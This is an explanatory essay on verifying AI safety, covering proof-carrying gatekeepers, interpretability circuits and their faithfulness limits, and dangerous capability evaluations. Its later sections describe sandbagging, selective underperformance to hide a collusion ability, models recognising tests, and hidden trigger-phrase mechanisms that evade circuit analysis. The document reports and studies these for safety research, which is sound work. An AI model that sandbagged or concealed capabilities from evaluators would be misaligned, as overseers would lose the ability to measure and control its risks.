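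Reachability tools already work this way on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, agrees that bounding a large network directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes instead a *gatekeeper*, a simple program between the AI and the world. The AI must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. The AI can then be as complicated as its developers like, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

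### The dispute over world models

Critics doubt that anyone can build a world model that is both sound and useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof holds in reality with probability at least 0.999^n after n steps. This lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, so the reply is most convincing for short tasks.

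They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs only one course of events that works, while a safety proof has to cover every course that could go wrong. An AI could therefore know enough to be dangerous without anyone knowing enough to prove it safe. Their remaining point, which is stronger, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can examine them.

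Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, stresses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be sound without being exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect humans, for example, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would raise some false alarms by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler rule, under which machines that make DNA should produce only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machines then don't need a model of the human body, and the list under-approximates the safe sequences as long as the board makes no mistakes.

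Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, disagreed in a comment on Ammann's post. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations that are still informative are feasible, and accused advocates of citing well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible but the dangers of general AI to show that it is necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also asked why a system with a guarantee would need the monitoring that Ammann recommends.

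The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. A monitor can detect when observations depart from the model and switch control to a simpler backup system, but this helps only if the departure shows up in the observations before the harm is done.

The charge of changing position is harder to answer. Ammann accepts that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Yet the post is also meant to cover AI systems that could manipulate the people who talk to them. Another commenter asked how to construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann would avoid needing one by limiting what the AI can communicate. If the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or stay silent, which leaves it at most one bit with which to influence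 anyone. The commenter had anticipated such a restriction and asked what share of economically valuable work it would still allow, but the post gives no figure.

Some critics also describe the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm, so a proof might show only that this probability is low enough. That makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still has to come from the world model.

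Ammann and Omohundro both expect AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce, and recent work supports them. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked proofs behind the rounding bounds. The tools helped with the ideas, proofs and software, while Murray audited the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems to make sure they expressed the intended mathematics. A similar audit of a world model would have to compare its definitions with the world itself, which a proof checker can't do.

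## Circuit claims in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs, whereas a verifier only bounds what those outputs can be. Interpretability researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that they claim produces a given behaviour. Such a claim could matter for safety if it identified, for example, which parts of a language model make it give harmful advice. But a circuit may leave out relevant components, and researchers can compare it with the model on only some inputs, so both the claim and the test are approximations.

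### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. The model gives every possible next token a score. On 100,000 such sentences, the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

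Researchers use *ablation* to find out what a component contributes. They replace its activation (the numbers it outputs) with a reference value and see what changes. Zero is a poor reference value because later components may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues instead used each attention head's average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as the task's sentences but no repeated name, so the average contains no information about the answer.

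They then worked backwards from the output. They looked for the heads that directly change the scores, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting explanation has three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* copy the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output.

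Including some helper heads, the circuit contains 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues left GPT-2's MLPs, which are layers of ordinary neurons, running throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains only part of the computation.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average score difference between the two names, and F(C) is the same average when all heads outside the circuit C are ablated.

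- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: for every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score markedly.

A complete circuit includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, which has nothing to do with a verifier being complete.

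The IOI circuit is fairly faithful: its score difference is within 0.46, or 13%, of the model's 3.56. But measuring faithfulness doesn't detect missing backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the model's score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit they tested without any backup heads differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit even though it left out heads they knew could do the copying.

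The completeness criterion detects such omissions by removing the same components from the circuit and the model and comparing how they perform. If a model has two identical parts and either is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But when that part is removed from both, the circuit fails, while the model still works using the other part.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and found only small differences. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the difference most. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, although it would have seemed complete from the random tests alone.

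### What a circuit leaves out and what a test misses

A circuit under-approximates the set of components that matter if every component in it contributes but components outside it do too. The test of whether a circuit matches the model is also an under-approximation, because it covers only some prompts and ablations and can miss cases where the two disagree.

The choice of prompts can change the result considerably. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares three GPT-2 circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), one derived from sentences with two people, one from sentences with three people, and one from sentences with added filler text. All three circuits, including the one derived from three-person sentences, were least faithful on sentences with three people.

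A circuit can match the model's average score difference and still disagree with the model, even on the prompts in the test. Suppose the model's score differences on two sentences are 7 and −1, so it gets the second one wrong. A circuit with differences of 3 and 3 has the same average and would count as perfectly faithful, although it gets the second sentence right.

A circuit can also err the other way, by including idle parts. The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but it over-approximates the set of components that matter, and calling it a circuit explains nothing. Removing components one at a time doesn't always expose the idle ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network that computes

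ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1.

The first two terms cancel, so the last one is enough to produce the output. But setting only one of the first two to zero changes the output, so both seem necessary until they are removed together. Both would also pass the minimality criterion above.

Many circuits leave out parts that matter and also include idle ones. They are neither over-approximations nor under-approximations of the set of components.

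### AND gates and OR gates

Backup heads are hard to find because of how researchers usually search. The two basic methods are *noising* and *denoising*. Noising ablates components in a normal run of the model and keeps those whose ablation changes the output. Denoising restores components to their normal values in a run on an altered prompt and keeps those whose restoration changes the output.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare the two on a toy model with two heads. Each head outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is ablated, and the next component receives their sum s. This component can combine them in different ways:

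- An AND gate computes ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are on.
- An OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if at least one head is on.
- An ADDER gate computes ReLU(s), so each head adds its own share. Here the second head outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Both on | One on | Both off | Ablate one head (noising) | Restore one head (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | output changes | no change |
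| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | output changes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | output changes | output changes |

Noising finds both heads of the AND gate. In the OR gate, ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a method that tests each head separately finds neither. A greedy search discards the first head it tests but leaves it ablated, so ablating the second drops the output from 1 to 0 and the search keeps that head. Which head it keeps depends only on the order of the search. Denoising finds both heads of the OR gate but at most one head of the AND gate.

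Keeping every head that either method finds recovers both gates. Chen and colleagues also use the results to label the gates: AND if only noising finds a connection, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. (These labels aren't fully reliable. A greedy search finds one head of an OR gate by both methods, for example, and would label it ADDER.)

Most researchers use noising because they want small, faithful circuits. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A search for such a circuit therefore discards the other OR inputs, which serve as backups.

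Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three search algorithms and three tasks, including IOI. With the same number of connections, the combined method's circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, but removing those circuits from the model did more damage. This suggests that the combined method missed fewer backups. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

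The combined method doesn't recover every kind of gate. Suppose a component is active whenever at least two of its three input heads are on. Ablating one head leaves the component active because the other two are still on, and restoring one head when all three are off doesn't activate it. Testing the heads one at a time therefore detects none of them, whether by ablation or restoration. Testing every combination would find them, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads.

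### Circuits that don't reproduce a model's errors

For safety, it matters more whether a circuit reproduces the model's failures than its successes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 new indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. The researchers ran four circuits on those 884 sentences and on 10,000 that GPT-2 small had completed correctly, setting everything outside each circuit to its average activation. One circuit was the original set of 26 heads, and automatic search algorithms found the other three.

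| Circuit | Size | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of sentences, but it fails to predict about 85% of GPT-2's mistakes. In those cases it picks the right name, since there are only two to choose from. Overall, it picks the wrong name less often than GPT-2 does, in about 0.6% of sentences compared with 0.9%.

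Errors are rare in this task, so the search for a circuit uses few of them, but this only partly explains why circuits reproduce errors poorly. On a set of science questions, the language model Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. In another test on IOI, they gave errors half the total weight during the search. This raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

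Errors might also be harder to reproduce because their margins are often small, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with similar margins. This narrowed the gap for some science questions, but all the IOI circuits still reproduced right answers better than wrong ones.

The type of ablation also affects this gap. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing activations with those from a single other sentence, the original circuit's agreement on errors rose to 40.6%, while its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. But in a task about documenting Python functions, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% versus 65.6%).

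To find out what the original circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues restored omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence. They searched 3,574 candidate head-position pairs and selected 63. On 26,000 fresh sentences with 225 errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Randomly chosen extensions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and shifting the original circuit's scores towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

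Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence, which plays no part in the original explanation. In a sentence with "gave a bone to", for example, Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt but replaced the information the added heads read from "bone" with the corresponding information for "snack". Such replacements restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced a language model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to interpret. The resulting *replacement model* gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases. To study a particular prompt, they added the remaining errors back as fixed corrections. The output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but the corrections remain unexplained.

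### Many circuits for one behaviour

A search for the circuit behind a task can return a different one each time, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, in which a model given a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" has to continue with D. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the tokens were in the training data.

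Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but the models may process both in much the same way. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency ranges gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single range also returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

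A common way of testing circuits evaluates a larger circuit than the one researchers claim to have found. If the circuit contains one connection from an attention head, the test keeps all of that head's outgoing connections. In one study, this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. They studied six tasks and five models, at two levels of detail:

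- Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, the components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit of another task.
- Circuits made of single neurons were specific but inconsistent. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's, but the corresponding median was only 3.9%.

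The choice of search algorithm greatly affected which components were included in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. When the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, two algorithms applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

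*Certified circuits* address a different source of variation, the examples used in the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep components that the search nearly always selects, reject those it nearly never selects, and leave the rest undecided. If each run drops each example with probability p and a decision needs more than a share τ of the runs, the decision can withstand

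r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the examples, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. With a stated confidence, adding, removing or swapping up to five examples then can't reverse any decision to keep or reject a component.

In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, the certified circuits were usually smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. But the certificate proves only that the selection is stable. A search that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten heads would be stable even if those heads reproduced the model badly.

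### Compact proofs

An upper bound on the disagreement needs a method that covers every input and every value the unexplained parts can take. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a model to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

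The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. This leaves out some parts of the models, such as a small direct effect of the last number on the output. An ordinary test would replace these parts with an average. Gross and colleagues instead assumed that these parts took the values most harmful to accuracy, a method they call *pessimal ablation*. If the model still gives the right answer under this assumption, it must also do so when the parts take their actual values.

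Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof checks the model on certain sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the results to determine whether it must be right on the others. Still shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately. For example, they bound the direct effect of the last number by taking the worst case over all possible last numbers once, rather than repeating the calculation for each possible maximum.

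Bounding the parts of a model separately causes the dependency problem again. Suppose y is 0 or 1, and one part of the model adds y to a score while another subtracts it. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −1, so the bound on the total is −1. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the second part's average for each value of y into the first part before taking the minimums. Here the second part is −y, so the first part becomes y − y = 0, the second becomes 0, and the bound is exact.

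The table gives the average results for the 151 models. The number of arithmetic operations measures the length of the proof.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with averages moved | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without moving averages | about 2 million | 34.9% |
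| Same approach, with a cruder bound on the last number's effect | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the bound much more. All the bounds are true, but the last one is far below the accuracy of random guessing.

Better explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and they gave higher guaranteed accuracy for models that followed this pattern more closely. Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately. The errors were small, but assuming that they combined in the worst possible way gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the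 proof useless. Gross and colleagues expect such compounding to be a major obstacle in larger models.

### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad and colleagues directly bound the disagreement between a circuit and a model. They join the two into a network that takes one input and returns both outputs. They then use α,β-CROWN, the verifier described earlier, to prove that the outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in small boxes around a few images. A second version instead keeps the images fixed and covers every value that the components outside the circuit take as the model's input varies over a region.

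The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, but only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the model. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked for a match only on the images themselves, then tested whether the resulting circuits matched the model throughout the boxes. The figures below are for the first version of the method and are averages over at least 100 circuits per network. Most of the circuits cover three images each.

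| Task | Components in network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that match throughout | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

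The ordinary searches took less than a second. Most of their circuits matched the model on the images but not on every slightly altered version of them. The certified circuits were only a little larger. When the verifier instead had to cover all values of the ablated components, the average time for CIFAR-10 rose to 90 minutes.

A certified circuit is more likely to include idle parts, because the search keeps a component it could have removed if the verifier runs out of time or raises a false alarm. Larger input regions also need larger circuits. For handwritten digits, making the regions five times as wide increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The certificate then covers more inputs, but the circuit is almost the whole network and explains very little. The certificates also rely on α,β-CROWN's assumption of exact arithmetic.

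These networks are tiny, with at most 72 components at the chosen level of detail. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and verifiers can handle only parts of it, so nobody can yet certify a circuit for the whole model in this way.

### Why a faithful circuit can't rule out a harmful mechanism

A faithful circuit shows that certain components are enough to reproduce a behaviour on the tested prompts. This doesn't establish that no harmful mechanism is present, which is a claim about all the other components and prompts. For example, suppose a model computes g(x) + h(x), where h produces harmful output if the prompt contains a secret phrase and is 0 otherwise. A circuit for g could be perfectly faithful, complete and minimal on prompts without the phrase, even though the model still contains h. Testing more prompts would reveal h only if one of them contained the phrase.

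Ruling out h requires a specification of harmful output and a bound, valid for every permitted prompt, on what the components outside the circuit can do. Compact proofs provide something similar for one-layer models, and Hadad and colleagues do so for small boxes of inputs around a few images. Neither method comes close to covering every prompt that users might give a language model.

Removing a harmful circuit may not stop the harmful behaviour, because a backup may take over, as happened when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads. If the behaviour does stop, the cause may be general damage to the model. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's heads and MLPs often harms performance on other tasks about as much.

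Circuits are more useful for showing that a problem exists than for ruling one out. However, a harmful output from a circuit alone may be spurious. The circuit runs with many components ablated, which may never happen in normal use, and those components may suppress the output in the full model. In GPT-2, for example, some attention heads lower the scores of the names they attend to. Researchers therefore need to confirm the problem by running the full model.

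Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit to design prompts that GPT-2 would get wrong. The circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make both names appear twice. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. GPT-2 makes these errors whether or not the circuit is complete.

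## Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a well-protected computer network. Developers rely heavily on these tests when they decide how to release a model, because verifiers can't yet bound a frontier model's behavior and researchers can use circuits to explain only small parts of one. They give the model tasks, record how well it does, and infer what it could help a criminal do or do on its own.

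Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out for a user who gets past the refusal. Evaluators therefore use prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance they obtain and the best that anyone could.

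### Successes and failures

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed on another attempt or with different prompts or tools. The runs that evaluators observe therefore under-approximate the model's behaviour set, like the three samples of x − x² earlier.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call evaluation results lower bounds on a model's capabilities. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and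 100% when it could try several times. Treating the original 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

A low score doesn't suggest that a model is hiding something. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far the lower bound falls short. They place all dangers on one scale of severity. A system's true level is y, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests above the true level always fail, so ŷ never exceeds y. If r(u) measures how well the tests cover level u, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level z is

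P(ŷ ≤ z) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from z to y.

Suppose r is 0.5 everywhere and the threshold for concern is at level 8. A system at level 10 escapes detection with probability e^(−0.5 × 2), or about 37%, and on average the estimate is about 2 levels too low. A system at level 8.2, just past the threshold, escapes detection about 90% of the time. The chance of a miss falls to 5% only when a system reaches level 14. Tests for dangers below level 8 don't reduce the chance of a miss, however many there are. Evaluators should therefore expect to notice a crossing late, and only more or better tests above the threshold can shorten the delay.

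### What lowers a score

Weak prompts and tools are the most familiar reason for a low score. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common remedies, such as prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. According to research the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

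The institute's team spent two months standardising its own experiments. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of any training, fix obvious failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They must also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist makes experiments easier to compare, but researchers using it still can't know when to stop. Barnett and Thiergart note that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance.

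*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. A score is therefore hard to interpret when it is published without its elicitation setup.

Recent models also do better with more resources. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results published with the model in September 2026, describes a test of RNA design. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. In the standard version, it has two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a second version, it has 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. The results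 don't show which of the three changes helped, because they were made together, but a real attacker wouldn't be limited to two hours.

Testing a model too few times can also hide a capability. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, its average score is close to zero, but someone who can try 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and success is easy to recognize. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) therefore separates average performance from best-case performance. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a crashed server or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A person can clear these obstacles by hand in a few long tests, but not in hundreds of short ones.

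Refusals have the same effect. Anthropic found that they lowered scores in several of its biology tests, so it used an earlier *helpful-only* version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

A model might also fail on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. For example, it might recognise a hacking test and do badly so that its developer adopts weaker security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in a subsection of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

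Finally, a test can be too easy to measure a strong model. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cybersecurity. A full score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, so that version has room to measure later improvements.

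### What raises a score

The drop from 100% to 39% could also be due to *contamination*. Older vulnerabilities are more likely to have public write-ups, and the model may have seen some of these in training. It isn't possible to separate this effect from a difference in difficulty using the two scores alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore requires reporting on contamination before a score is read as a measure of capability. Anthropic avoided the problem in the RNA test by using unpublished sequences from a biotechnology company.

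Leaked answers matter most in tests of skill, because a model that has memorised the solution to a hacking exercise may be unable to solve a new one. But if the information itself is dangerous, a model that has memorised it can still pass it on.

A score can also overstate the danger because the test is only a *proxy*, a task that stands in for one too dangerous or slow to test directly. In one of Anthropic's proxies, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus but escape DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic says the automatic grading may pass designs that wouldn't produce a working virus and reject some approaches that could be valid. The test can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and Anthropic plans to drop it.

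### When an easy test is worth failing

An easy proxy is a poor way to prove that a model is dangerous but a good way to show that it isn't. Suppose any model that could do the real task could also do the test. A model that fails the test, despite good elicitation, then can't do the real task. A harder test has the opposite strength:

| Test | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than the real task | the real task may still be out of reach | the real task is out of reach too |
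| Harder than the real task | the real task is within reach | the real task may still be within reach |

A model's failure on a capability test rules out a harm only if every way of causing that harm requires the tested skill. A model that can't design RNA sequences itself might still get them from a specialised program or a human expert.

Developers used to get much of their reassurance from tests that models failed, but the strongest models now pass many of them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable capability. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also matched the best people in the US job market on an RNA test, which Anthropic calls "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. These results no longer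 rule out that the model could help make a weapon, though they don't prove that it could.

Evaluators have to rely on human judgement here, and it varies. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading specialist). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. Some of this variation may come from how the experts questioned the model. Anthropic staff with scientific training who tried a similar exercise reported that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers.

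### Can an evaluation give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities, because better prompts, scaffolds or training may always elicit more capability. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer instead defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a similar or easier task, elicits the best performance it can, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound for the real deployment.

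To establish the bound, the developer replaces every person or model it doesn't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a *bounding adversary*. A hired team stands in for criminal users, and a model prompted or trained to cause as much harm as it can stands in for the untrusted model. If the stand-ins can't cause serious harm in a realistic test, the originals shouldn't be able to either.

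This resembles pessimal ablation, which assumed the worst about a network's unexplained parts. But there a calculation proved that nothing worse was possible. Here the developer has to argue that the stand-ins are bad enough, and each premise of the argument can fail:

| Premise | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers | the attackers include a state with its own specialists, or anyone who can retrain stolen weights |
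| Conditions stay the same after the test | somebody publishes a better scaffold or training method |
| The developer has listed every way in which the model might underperform | the model has a habit nobody thought of, such as copying a weaker human approach |
| Helpful-only training removes most of these habits | the model underperforms only on a few important tasks that this training doesn't include |
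| The remaining habits are unlikely, or extra training covers them | the model can sandbag selectively, and does so on the test tasks but not on the training tasks |
| The training penalises underperformance | people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work |
| Training that penalises underperformance removes it | there are too few examples, or the model avoids trying the strategies that training would reward |

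The first premise is the easiest to check. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. It can't represent the whole machine learning community, whose methods keep improving, so Clymer suggests repeating the tests as new methods appear. This works only while the developer controls the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers complete this testing before they release a model's weights, because they can't withdraw the weights later.

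Selective sandbagging is harder to rule out. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five, and tests it on the rest. One of the test tasks is to collude secretly with another model, and the model fails. It may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging on this one task because collusion would be especially useful to it. More varied training tasks would help, but if they are too similar to the test, the model may learn the dangerous skill from them, and its score would then overstate what the original model could do. If they are too different, the sandbagging may survive, so reducing the risk of a false alarm increases the risk of missing a real capability.

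Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also fail, because a model could avoid ever trying its best strategies, and training would then never reward them. Clymer thinks people can often prevent this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. But people would need to know which strategies work, and for some tasks, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, the model may be able to use better strategies than the ones people know.

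Developers can test their elicitation methods on a model whose hidden ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues proposed doing this with *password-locked* models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers then try to recover the model's full ability without the password. If a method succeeds with several differently built models, it will probably work on similar cases. But a model that hides an ability without being trained to do so by researchers may hide it differently. Researchers can also confirm recovery only up to the level of ability they already knew about.

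In 2025, Clymer thought that models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough for a capability evaluation. That argument is weaker now because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat better at acting covertly than its earlier models, although the company still rates the resulting risk as low.

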